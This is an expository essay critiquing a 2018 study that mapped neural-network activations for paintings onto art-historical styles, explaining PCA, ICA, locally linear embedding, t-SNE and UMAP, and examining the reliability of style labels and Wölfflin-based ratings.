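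Neither collection in the 2018 study is balanced across periods. Besides the missing eighteenth century, Artchive has few paintings from the early nineteenth century or from after the Second World War, while WikiArt leans heavily towards the twentieth century. In WikiArt, the axes that correlate most closely with date are not always the first two, which Elgammal and colleagues attribute to the imbalance. That explanation is plausible, but it undermines their statement that the first two axes "explain most of the variance in art history", since the share of variance each axis explains depends on which paintings are in the collection. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of paintings from each period would show which axes keep their rank.

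### Independent component analysis

In the example of properties A and B, PCA mixed two unrelated properties because it could use only perpendicular directions. ICA can separate them. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. Likewise, ICA treats each activation as a weighted sum of hidden sources and tries to recover both the sources and the weights.

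ICA can do this because it assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, which is all that PCA ensures. Suppose two scores can only take the combinations (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), all equally likely. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because if the first score is 1, the second must be 0.

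ICA usually begins by whitening the data, which means finding the principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation so that all have a variance of 1. In the example, whitening turns the direction of A into (0.71, −0.71) and that of B into (0.71, 0.71). The two directions were 45 degrees apart and are now perpendicular, so a single rotation can align the axes with both.

ICA chooses the rotation that gives the least Gaussian directions. These are the best candidates for the original sources, because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. One measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Property A is always +1 or −1, so its kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. The first principal axis mixes A and B, and its standardised scores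 are √2, 0, 0 and −√2 for the four possible combinations. Their average fourth power is 2, so the kurtosis is −1, which is closer to zero, as expected of a mixture.

If the sources were Gaussian, the whitened points would form a cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no rotation would be better than any other. ICA works only if at most one source is Gaussian.

FastICA, the algorithm in the 2018 study, searches for these directions in the whitened space.

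1. Start with a random direction w of length one.
2. Replace it with E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)] w, where x is a painting's whitened point, E is the average over all paintings, g is a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, and g′ is its slope.
3. Rescale the result to a length of one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the direction stops changing.

In the example, w has two coordinates, one along the whitened direction of A and the other along that of B. If g is the cube function, which corresponds to measuring kurtosis, each update cubes both coordinates, apart from a common factor. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), w moves to (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.07), and then almost exactly (1, 0), which is the direction of A. To find several components, the algorithm updates several directions and keeps them perpendicular in the whitened space, so that no two converge to the same source.

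Like PCA, ICA does not determine the sign of a component, and it also leaves the component's order and scale undetermined. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so there is no first or most important independent component.

A real network's activations are unlikely to meet ICA's assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, notes that classical ICA requires as many sources as there are dimensions, and that a network's features may not be independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) reports that the components ICA finds in real data are only approximately independent. In a style classifier, for example, if a tenth of the paintings are Baroque and a tenth are Cubist, independence would require one painting in a hundred to be both, which is implausible.

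Even so, ICA can produce useful axes when its assumptions fail. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to three language models and found that its components consistently detected concepts from a few coordinates better than principal components did. They conclude that a non-Gaussian distribution is a better sign of an interpretable direction than high variance. However, they first had to make the algorithm more stable. On a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, a standard version reached an acceptable solution in only 2 of 12 layers. This rose to 10 layers after they rescaled every activation vector to the same length and accepted solutions in which a few components were still changing.

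### The seven components in VGGNet

Elgammal and colleagues applied FastICA to VGGNet's activations for the Artchive paintings. They first used PCA to keep the seven dimensions that held 95% of the variance, then looked for independent components within them. The variance cut-off therefore fixed the number of independent components at seven before they ran ICA.

They plotted each component against date and labelled them A to G. Five lined up with a style or a broader group of styles.

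| Component | Style or group |
|---|---|
| A | Baroque |
| C | Cubism |
| D | Post-Impressionism |
| E | Abstract art |
| F | Renaissance |

The other two, B and G, contrasted several styles. (The main text names B and F as the contrasting pair, but it also lists F as the Renaissance component, so the figure caption, which gives B and G, is probably right.)

Components that match styles are not very surprising in a network trained to separate styles. Suppose a style makes up 5% of the paintings, and a direction gives all of them one value and all other paintings another. The excess kurtosis along that direction is 1/(0.05 × 0.95) − 6, or about 15, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, so it tends to find ones that isolate a small group, and training on style labels creates such groups. On this reading, the Baroque, Cubism and Post-Impressionism components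 mostly recover the training labels.

The Renaissance and abstract components are more interesting because the training labels didn't indicate that the classes in each belonged together. The labels split the Renaissance into four classes and had no class for abstract art as a whole. The network seems to have grouped these classes because the paintings look alike, although they could be alike in subject matter as well as in style.

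The researchers note in a footnote that FastICA can find at most seven directions in a seven-dimensional space, but the activations may contain more directions along which a few paintings lie far from the rest. They give this as the reason only some axes lined up with styles. With twenty styles and seven dimensions, most styles could not have their own axis.

This also weakens another of their conclusions, that the components reveal which styles are opposites. Seven axes have fourteen ends, fewer than the number of styles, so two styles may be at opposite ends of an axis because there are too few axes and not because they differ in a historically meaningful way.

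The choice of seven dimensions may have shaped the components. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that adding one more dimension can make rotated components look quite different, whereas ordinary principal components stay the same. ICA is a rotation of whitened principal components, so the same concern applies. Running ICA again with six, eight and ten dimensions would show whether a Baroque component appears each time.

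The study's description of these axes is confusing because the main text calls them orthogonal (perpendicular), while a footnote calls them a non-orthogonal basis of the original activation space. Both descriptions can be right because they apply to different spaces. FastICA keeps its directions perpendicular in the whitened space, but undoing the whitening stretches some directions more than others, which changes the angles. In the earlier example, A and B are 90 degrees apart after whitening but 45 degrees apart in the original space.

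Because of this difference, the weights that measure a component are not generally the same as the direction in which the component moves a point. In that example, raising A moves the point along (1, 0), but measuring A requires subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Liu and Han call the directions of movement the writing map and the measuring weights the reading map. A researcher who wanted to alter a painting's activations along the Baroque component would need the writing map.

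### Do extreme scores identify representative artists?

Elgammal and colleagues noticed that well-known artists appeared at the far ends of the axes. Van Eyck and Dürer stood out for the Northern Renaissance, Rembrandt and Rubens for the Baroque, Monet for Impressionism, and Picasso and Braque for Cubism. The researchers call these artists the "distinctive representatives" of their styles and say their positions quantitatively confirm what art historians have observed.

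But a distinctive artist is not necessarily a representative one. A representative painting, in the usual sense, is typical of its style and would lie near the style's average rather than at its edge. In the plot of VGGNet's first three principal components, Post-Impressionism forms two separate groups, one dominated by Van Gogh and the other by Cézanne, so the two artists cannot both be at the centre of the style. Impressionism forms a spike in the same plot, with Pissarro, Caillebotte and Manet at its base and Monet and Renoir at its tip. The researchers interpret this as a progression from less to more painterly. If they are right, the tip shows which artists took one feature of Impressionism furthest, but that does not make Monet more typical than Pissarro.

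An extreme position can also result from the classifier's confidence. Doubling all of a painting's activations in the last layer roughly doubles its style scores. In the earlier example with three styles, this would raise the probability of Baroque from 0.67 to 0.87. Such increases reduce the training loss when the label is correct, so training pushes easily classified paintings outwards. A painting may be easy to classify because the network was trained on it, or on many others by the same artist. WikiArt very probably contains many of the famous works in Artchive, so this could have affected even the smaller collection.

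The number of paintings per artist also affects which artists appear at the extremes of an axis. Suppose a style has 100 paintings, 40 by one artist, and their positions along an axis are unrelated to who painted them. That artist still has a 40% chance of holding the most extreme position, and on average will have four of the ten most extreme paintings. The effect on the axes themselves could be larger still, because an artist with many similar works can create a direction of high variance. Henri Rousseau formed a group almost by himself in the VGGNet plot, which could mean that his work is unusual or that Artchive has few other naïve painters.

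Finally, Artchive was unlikely to produce surprises, because almost any artist at the end of an axis would have been famous. It has 60 artists, an average of three per style, and Elgammal and colleagues used it because it represents important artists well. They report consistent results for the 62,000 WikiArt paintings, which are by many more artists. This is better evidence, although the network had trained on most of those images.

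In a fairer test, art historians would list the most representative artists of each style in advance. Researchers would then take equal numbers of works by each artist and exclude those artists from training. They would compare the list with two rankings, one by distance from the style's average and one by position along the axis. Rescaling every painting's activations to the same length, as Liu and Han did with language models, would remove much of the effect of confidence. If Monet and Rembrandt still lay at the ends of their axes, their positions would more likely reflect something visible in their paintings.

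## Nonlinear reduction and what its maps preserve

A weighted sum of activations gives a flat view of the activation space, which can place distant paintings on top of one another if the paintings lie along a curved sheet. Elgammal and colleagues therefore also used locally linear embedding (LLE), which is designed to preserve each painting's relation to its nearest neighbours but not longer distances. Some of their most striking claims, such as that Cézanne's paintings form a bridge between Impressionism and Cubism, come from the resulting maps.

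### Locally linear embedding

Roweis and Saul (2000), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, introduced the method, which has three steps.

1. Find each painting's K nearest neighbours in the activation space.
2. Find the weights that best rebuild each painting from its neighbours. If xᵢ is the list of activations for painting i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its neighbour j, the weights minimise Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ|². Each painting's weights must sum to one.
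3. Keep the weights fixed and find the low-dimensional points yᵢ that they rebuild best, by minimising Σᵢ |yᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ|².

If a painting at (2, 2) has neighbours at (1, 1) and (5, 5), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 rebuild it exactly. If the neighbours land at 0 and 8 on the new axis, the painting should land at 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2, still a quarter of the way from the first neighbour to the second. Moving, rotating or enlarging the whole group leaves the weights unchanged, so they can carry over from 512 dimensions to two.

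Putting every painting at the same point would make the error in the third step zero. LLE prevents this by requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The solution is again a set of eigenvectors, but with the smallest eigenvalues. The first LLE coordinate is therefore the one with the smallest rebuilding error, not necessarily the one with the most variance.

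LLE's fixed variance can produce long spikes. Suppose 1% of the paintings have almost no links to the rest. A coordinate can then give this group one value and all other paintings another with almost no reconstruction error. Because each coordinate must have mean 0 and variance 1, the group lands at 9.95 and the others at −0.10. A group of 10% would land at only 3, with the others at −0.33. The smaller group lies further out even if its paintings are no more unusual, so the length of a spike in an LLE map doesn't measure how distinctive a style is. Elgammal and colleagues remark that Cubism sticks out "as a singularity" in most of their representations, including plots of principal components, where this effect doesn't arise.

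*Think Globally, Fit Locally* (Saul and Roweis, 2003) advises checking that the neighbour links connect all the points and analysing any disconnected groups separately. This matters for a style classifier because training tends to draw points of the same style together, which weakens the links between styles.

The 2018 paper first calls its method "Laplacian Eigen Embedding" and later "Local Linear Embedding" (LLE), citing Roweis and Saul both times. The citation suggests that the researchers used LLE, which rebuilds each point from a weighted combination of its neighbours. Laplacian eigenmaps is a different method that places linked points close together without solving for such weights, but the two can give similar results. When a point has more neighbours than there are dimensions, many sets of weights rebuild it perfectly, so LLE needs a penalty on large weights to choose among them.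 According to *LLE with low-dimensional neighborhood representation* (2008), a heavy penalty brings the solution close to that of Laplacian eigenmaps.

A layer of 512 units has more dimensions than the 2018 map has neighbours (100), so a penalty is not strictly necessary. But nine dimensions held 95% of the variance in that network, and without a penalty the weights would depend heavily on the remaining 5%. Elgammal and colleagues report the number of neighbours but not the penalty, so anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess it.

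### Cézanne, El Greco and Dürer

The main LLE map comes from the fine-tuned AlexNet with reduced layers. Its first coordinate follows date quite closely, and its first two also correlate with the Wölfflin ratings. The styles run from the Renaissance through Baroque, Romanticism and Realism to Impressionism.

The map branches at Post-Impressionism. Cézanne's works separate from those of the other Post-Impressionists and lead towards early Cubist paintings by Picasso and Braque and abstract works by Kandinsky. Art historians have long considered Cézanne a key figure in the move towards Cubism. Elgammal and colleagues call the bridge he forms between the movements "a quantifiable connection in the data, not just a metaphorical term", but they don't give a number for it.

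They also noticed that some Renaissance and Mannerist works lie outside the Renaissance cluster, close to art of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Most are by El Greco and Dürer, with some by Raphael, Mantegna and Michelangelo. The El Greco paintings include *Laocoön* and *View of Toledo*. The researchers suggest that influential works appear out of chronological order because they are similar to the later art they may have influenced.

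Influence is only one way for two paintings to become similar, since two artists could arrive at distorted figures or a restricted palette independently. The network had no information about which painters had seen whose work. Elsewhere in the paper, Elgammal and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that some modern styles share linear and planar form with the Renaissance. The map doesn't show which explanation is correct. A historian would want other evidence of influence, such as letters, copies or records of what a painter had seen.

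They also describe two "orthogonal planes" in art before 1900, one spanned by the fourth and sixth coordinates for the difference between Renaissance and Baroque, and one spanned by the fifth and sixth for the difference between Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. Any two such planes are perpendicular when the coordinates are drawn as perpendicular axes. It is more informative that the two contrasts fell on different coordinates, although LLE's rule that coordinates be uncorrelated encourages this too.

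### Choosing the number of neighbours

Five styles stood out in Elgammal and colleagues' map partly because of how many neighbours they used per painting. They used 100 to show the overall trend, then reduced the number to 25 to "accentuate" distinctive works. With 25, the paintings lined up in thin structures that ended in Raphael's *St Catherine* (Renaissance), a Rembrandt self-portrait (Baroque), Monet's *Water Lilies* (Impressionism), Braque's *Violin and Candlestick* (Cubism) and Malevich's *Red Square* (abstract art).

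The maps most likely show the 1,485 Artchive paintings, the collection the researchers mainly used for plots. If so, the twenty styles average about 74 paintings each. A painting in a style of that size has only 73 possible neighbours from the same style, so with K = 100 at least 27 of its neighbours must come from other styles. This setting therefore guarantees some connection between styles, but it does not determine which styles connect.

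The collection also has about 25 paintings per artist. With K = 25, nearly all of a painting's neighbours could be by the same artist, so some of the thin structures may reflect individual artists rather than styles. Colouring the map by artist would show whether this happened.

Saul and Roweis tested LLE on points from an S-shaped sheet, using twelve values of K, the number of neighbours, between 5 and 60. LLE flattened the sheet correctly over a wide range of values but failed when K was too small or too large. The method assumes that each neighbourhood is approximately flat, which is no longer true when K is too large. Saul and Roweis could recognise a correct result because they had made the sheet. Nobody knows the right shape for a map of paintings, so the best available check is to see which features persist over many settings. The Cézanne and El Greco connections appear with both 100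 and 25 neighbours, which is some evidence for them.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Many studies of neural networks use two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, to draw activations in two dimensions. In t-SNE, the affinity of painting i for painting j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their activations and the sum runs over all the other paintings. The method chooses each σᵢ so that every painting has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It averages the affinities in both directions and scales them to get pᵢⱼ. On the map, the affinity qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + rᵢⱼ²), where rᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points. The algorithm moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Separating two close neighbours raises this sum a lot, whereas misplacing two distant paintings relative to each other usually changes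 it very little.

UMAP builds a weighted graph of nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on the map so that a similar graph of their positions there matches the first. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains that it does this by minimising the cross-entropy between the two graphs.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, used artificial data to show which features of a t-SNE plot can mislead.

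- Cluster size. Two clusters looked about equally large although one was ten times as spread out as the other, because the method adapts to local density.
- Gaps between clusters. With three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the values they tried worked.
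- Apparent groups. Random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud formed clumps at a perplexity of 2.
- Apparent curves. When a tight cluster lay inside a much wider one, the outer points formed a ring at a perplexity of 50, which a viewer could mistake for a one-dimensional sequence.

The horizontal and vertical axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning either, because the t-SNE objective depends only on distances between points, and rotating the map by any angle gives an equally good solution. The correlation between horizontal position and date would therefore change with the rotation. This makes t-SNE a poor choice for the 2018 study's procedure, which interprets axes one at a time.

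Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the strength of clustering in the original data can't always be recovered from the plot, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), adding the constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose a painting has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 9, so one is three times as far away as the other. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, so the distances differ by only 4%, but the affinities are the same as before. Clearly separated styles and barely separated ones could therefore produce the same map.

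They also showed that adding a single point at the average of two high-dimensional clusters can stop t-SNE from displaying the clusters separately. t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters too, so an unusual painter might look typical. The single-point attack relied on nearly all distances in the data being about the same, which is common in high dimensions. Layers that use only six to ten dimensions are probably less vulnerable to it than the original ResNet layer, which needed 491.

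### How many neighbours survive?

Measures of fidelity compare each painting's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the activation space. Suppose a painting's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in the activation space, and A, B and D on the map. Two of the original three remain, so the neighbour overlap, also called recall, is 2/3. Another measure, the Jaccard distance, is one minus the fraction of neighbours in either list that appear in both. Here two of the four do, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

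Trustworthiness, unlike either of these measures, distinguishes a near miss from a serious error, because it penalises false neighbours according to how far down the true ranking they come. If D is the tenth nearest painting, the penalty is 10 − 3 = 7. The worst possible map would show the 17th, 18th and 19th nearest as neighbours, for a penalty of 14 + 15 + 16 = 45. If every painting had a penalty of 7, the trustworthiness would be 1 − 7/45, or 0.84.

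Continuity applies the same calculation to neighbours that the map has lost. If C is the fourth nearest on the map, its penalty is 4 − 3 = 1, and if every painting had the same penalty, continuity would be 0.98. Trustworthiness is more relevant to the El Greco reading, because it tests whether paintings that look close on the map really are close.

Biologists have debated how well t-SNE and UMAP do on such measures. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, examined maps of cells whose original coordinates are levels of gene activity. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction and found an average Jaccard distance above 0.7, or fewer than 14 shared neighbours. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings before and after reduction correlated at 0.4 or less. Within small groups of cells, the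 ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange the cells in the outline of an elephant, to show how little the overall shape of a map means. On two measures based on distances within and between cell types, the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

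Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They tested whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% for the elephant and for the first two principal components. Neighbour overlap was above 15% but still under 40% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 5% for the other two.

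Lause and colleagues make a good case that these maps are not arbitrary. A cell's neighbours on the map are often not its exact neighbours in the original data, but they are usually of the same type. This supports conclusions about which points belong together, but gives much less support to conclusions about how the groups are arranged, such as a bridge from Impressionism to Cubism. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances, and Lause and colleagues recommend checking any insight in the original data. Their results are for cells, not paintings, and do not cover LLE, but Elgammal and colleagues report no fidelity measure for their own maps.

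### Stability under small changes

A map can also score well on fidelity but be unstable. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, repeatedly changed a dataset slightly, for example by removing points or adding noise or outliers, and each time made a new map and measured its fidelity. t-SNE generally did well on the usual measures, but small changes to the data could alter clusters and trajectories that a viewer would notice.

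Repeating a method on unchanged data is a weaker test, because every run can show the same false structure. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a structureless three-dimensional cloud, the runs were almost identical, but all showed the same false areas of high and low density. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run and taking the median map reduced such artefacts without much loss of quality.

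LLE has no random starting point, so repeated runs on the same activations always give the same map, and their agreement isn't evidence that the map is right. A useful test would instead leave out some paintings, add noise to the activations, or retrain the network from different starting weights.

### Exploratory use in astronomy

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, used a map of activations more cautiously. Their network takes telescope images from which an earlier image of the same patch of sky has been subtracted, and classifies a remaining spot as either a real event, such as a supernova, or an artefact.

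Researchers applied UMAP to the last hidden layer of a network that separates real events from artefacts, trying 20 combinations of two settings. They chose one by how widely it spread the points, which they said was not an objective measure of quality. They could colour the map by the network's uncertainty and by how clearly each spot in the images stood out from the background. Most of the network's errors lay near the boundary between real events and artefacts. One region of the artefacts contained paired bright and dark residues from misaligned images, although the network had no label for that type.

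Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from long distances on the map, which they describe as a qualitative complement to their other analyses. They measured accuracy and uncertainty separately from the map, so none of their main results depends on its shape. They do not report whether the region of misaligned images also appears with the other settings. Readers can still check what the region contains by looking at the images, but they cannot tell whether Cézanne's paintings lie between two styles in a 512-dimensional space by looking at the paintings.

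### Testing the Cézanne bridge

Elgammal and colleagues report that the Cézanne connection and the El Greco and Dürer connection both appear consistently across their networks, though in different forms. The VGGNet plot of principal components also has a group of mostly Cézanne paintings at the base of the Cubist spike. This is good evidence that LLE did not create the Cézanne connection by itself. The training labels could still have contributed, since all the networks learned from the same ones. If WikiArt labels some of Cézanne's paintings Impressionist and others Post-Impressionist or Cubist, training could spread his work across those styles. Counting how many of his paintings have each label would be a simple first check.

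The next check is to measure distances in the activation space. Suppose the average Impressionist and average Cubist paintings are 10 units apart, and the average Cézanne is 6 units from each. Going from one style to the other through Cézanne takes 12 units, only 20% more than the direct route. A painter 9 units from each would make the route 80% longer than the direct one, but a two-dimensional map could place both painters between the two styles. Calculating this detour for all 60 artists would show whether Cézanne's is unusually short.

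That comparison matters because twenty styles form 190 pairs, and some artist is bound to lie between some of them. Cézanne is a better candidate than most, since art historians had connected him with Cubism long before anyone trained a network. But the researchers did not predict in advance which artists would fall between which styles, so readers can't tell how many other apparent links between styles in the map they left out.

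The strictest test would leave Cézanne out of the training set and retrain the network several times. If the detour through his paintings between Impressionism and Cubism were still unusually short, even when researchers removed random subsets of the other paintings, his own labels could not be the cause. His position would come from what his paintings have in common with those of other artists.

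## How reliable the style labels and concept ratings are

Even a network trained without Cézanne would learn from labels that people chose for the other paintings. The claims about Wölfflin also depend on how well people rated the paintings. Random errors in the ratings make a correlation look weaker than it is, but it can look stronger if raters let a painting's known style influence their scores.

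### Who rated the paintings

Elgammal and colleagues do not report how many art historians rated the 1,000 Artchive paintings, whether more than one person rated each painting, or how closely the raters agreed. They do say that labelling art requires experts and that typical crowdsourcing workers are not qualified.

Two later studies, which share some researchers, relied on briefly trained survey participants anyway. Jha, Chang and Elhoseiny (2021), in *Wölfflin's Affective Generative Analysis for Visual Art*, collected ratings for 1,000 real artworks from 1400 to 2000 and 800 images made by generative networks. Participants got an explanation of one pair at a time, saw examples of both sides, and rated works from 1 (clearly linear, for instance) to 5 (clearly painterly). Five people rated each work on each pair, for 45,000 ratings in total. The researchers averaged the five ratings and rescaled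 the average to between 0 and 1. Khan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AI Art Neural Constellation*, used the same method for 6,000 works from WikiArt and 3,200 generated images. Neither study reports how closely the raters agreed.

Experts and trained participants are likely to make different mistakes. An art historian who recognises a Rembrandt may rate it as painterly because textbooks describe him that way. The rating would partly repeat the style label, so it would correlate with the axes of a network trained on style labels even if the network had learned nothing about painterly form.

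The survey participants probably recognised fewer of the paintings, but they had only a short explanation to work from. Jha and colleagues describe absolute clarity as realistic representation, whereas Wölfflin meant that a picture shows its subject completely. A Baroque scene with lifelike figures half lost in shadow therefore fits the survey's description of absolute clarity, even though it has relative clarity in Wölfflin's sense, so five raters could agree about it without their ratings measuring his concept.

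### How rating errors affect a correlation

Suppose each rating is a true value plus a random error. The errors are unrelated to a painting's position on the axis, so on average they add nothing to the top of the formula for r. But they increase the spread of the ratings, which is in the bottom, and r shrinks. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true values. If the axis positions also contain random errors, then

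observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the axis).

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.51.

A trained network gives an image the same position on the axis every time, so the axis has a reliability of 1 for claims about that network. Retraining would shift the paintings' positions, and those shifts count as error for claims about style classifiers in general.

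Averaging ratings from several people makes them more reliable. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five has a reliability of (5 × 0.4)/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77. The highest correlation any axis could have with the ratings then rises from √0.4 = 0.63 to √0.77 = 0.88, so it matters a good deal whether one art historian or several made the 2018 ratings.

Unequal reliability can also change which concept seems to fit an axis best. Suppose an axis has a true correlation of 0.6 with the linear/painterly pair and 0.5 with the planar/recessional pair, but the ratings for these pairs have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The observed correlations would be 0.42 and 0.47, so a researcher would name the axis after the wrong pair. Elgammal and colleagues interpret each of their first two axes by the pair that correlates most with it, and without reliability figures nobody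 can rule out this error. Comparisons with date have the same problem, since the dates of most paintings are probably more reliable than any rating of their form.

The standard deviations that Khan and colleagues report give a rough minimum for the reliability of the later ratings. On the planar/recessional pair, scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 for human art and 0.12 for the least varied set of generated images. The second figure includes rating error, so the error variance for those images can't exceed 0.12², or 0.0144. If rating error was about the same for human art, it makes up at most 0.0144/0.0361, or 40%, of the variance there, and the reliability is at least 0.60. The same calculation gives minimums between 0.67 and 0.78 for the other four pairs.

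These minimums would be too high if the generated images were easier to rate. Still, they suggest that averaging five trained participants' ratings gives usable scores. They also limit how much unreliable ratings could have lowered the correlations. The strongest correlation that Khan and colleagues found between a principal component of their ResNet and the planar/recessional pair was 0.19, and correcting it for a reliability of 0.60 raises it only to 0.25.

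### Some pairs are harder to judge than others

In *WP-CLIP*, Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to predict the ratings that Jha and colleagues had collected for real art, then tested it on the generated images. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.57 for linear/painterly, 0.54 for absolute/relative clarity, 0.39 for closed/open form, 0.33 for planar/recessional and 0.30 for multiplicity/unity. The low correlations might mean that the ratings were poor or that CLIP failed to learn those pairs. Testing on generated images could also have lowered all five correlations, because scores for those images vary less, so rating error makes up a larger share of the variance.

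Ghildyal and colleagues also showed pairs of generated images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and asked which image was more linear, more planar and so on. For pairs that participants had rated about two points or more apart, Gemini's answers matched their ratings in 18 of 20 comparisons for linear/painterly, but in only 8 of 20 for multiplicity/unity, which is no better than guessing. The published prompt names the pair of concepts without defining it, so Gemini's answers depended on what it had learned about Wölfflin's terms. Gemini may have misinterpreted multiplicity/unity, and newer models might do better, or the participants' idea of unity may have differed from the one in art books.

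The term is hard to apply consistently. In one paragraph, Ghildyal and colleagues say that Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* has more unity than three other paintings, and then that it leans towards multiplicity. They also say that Botticelli's *Adoration of the Magi* has unity because its colours blend, although Wölfflin characterised the Renaissance by multiplicity.

### Do art historians agree with WikiArt?

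Elgammal and colleagues looked through the WikiArt labels and judged them inaccurate, but did not measure how inaccurate they are. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* by Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) provides some figures. Six art historians on their team each named the style of 50 works, ten from each of five styles. The historians answered before seeing the prediction of the AI model being studied, and could not change their answers afterwards.

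The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two sets of labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The average kappa between WikiArt and each historian was 0.55, which is usually called moderate. WikiArt's labels were spread evenly over five styles, so a historian guessing among them would match a fifth of the labels by chance. A kappa of 0.55 therefore means that the average historian agreed with WikiArt on 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 64% of the works, or 32 of the 50.

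Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by counting how many pairs of raters agree on each work. Six raters form 15 pairs. If four say Baroque and two say Rococo, six pairs agree on Baroque and one on Rococo, so the agreement on that work is 7/15, or 47%. Over all 50 works, Fleiss' kappa among the historians was 0.52. If they used the five styles about equally often, two historians agreed about 62% of the time on average.

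In this sample, historians disagreed with WikiArt about as often as they disagreed with one another. Some of what looks like bad labelling is probably real ambiguity about style, which better annotators would not remove. The sample was small, though, and not random, since the researchers chose seven works per style that the model had classified correctly and three that it had not. They had also grouped similar styles together, so agreement could well be higher across the twenty classes used in 2018, which range from the Early Renaissance to Pop art.

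The historians noted that Romanticism and Realism, which make up 24% of the labelled images in the 2018 study, are not clearly separated in the dataset. If annotators use the two labels almost interchangeably for similar paintings, a network does best by splitting its probability between them, which tends to place those paintings between the two styles in the activation space. The styles would then look close partly because annotators confused them. Random labelling mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out over thousands of images.

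### What the labels describe

Supervised learning takes its categories from existing metadata, so Wasielewski (2023) argues in *Computational Formalism* that researchers need to examine closely how images got their labels. She also warns that a larger collection of cultural data isn't necessarily more accurate, since it still reflects the interests of the people who chose which works to digitise.

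WikiArt's volunteers apply labels that rest on different criteria. "Northern Renaissance" refers partly to a place and "Late Renaissance" to a period. "Naïve art and Primitivism" often reflects a painter's lack of formal training more than how the pictures look. Untrained painters' work need not look alike, so a network may learn to recognize individual artists in this class rather than a shared style. That would fit the VGGNet plot, in which Henri Rousseau's paintings formed a group almost by themselves.

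Wasielewski points out that image datasets favour two-dimensional works and tend to equate art with painting, although much art since the 1960s has been installation, performance or video. Elgammal and colleagues removed sculpture and photography from their collections. Their Minimalism class therefore lacks the sculptures the movement is best known for, and any axis that separates Minimalism from other styles describes only Minimalist paintings.

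The network receives photographs of the paintings. Lighting, camera settings and old varnish can all make a picture look yellow, and the network cannot distinguish between these causes. If photographs of one group of paintings share a colour cast, the network can use it to recognise their style.

### Do Wölfflin's pairs suit modern art?

Khan and colleagues assume that the pairs also apply to art outside the Renaissance and Baroque, and to generated images. This assumption is hardest to defend for abstract painting. Malevich's *Red Square* depicts no subject that could be clear or obscure, and its single shape has few parts to balance against one another. A rater still has to choose a number, and the middle of the scale means "borderline", so a painting to which the linear/painterly pair doesn't apply can get the same score as one halfway between the two.

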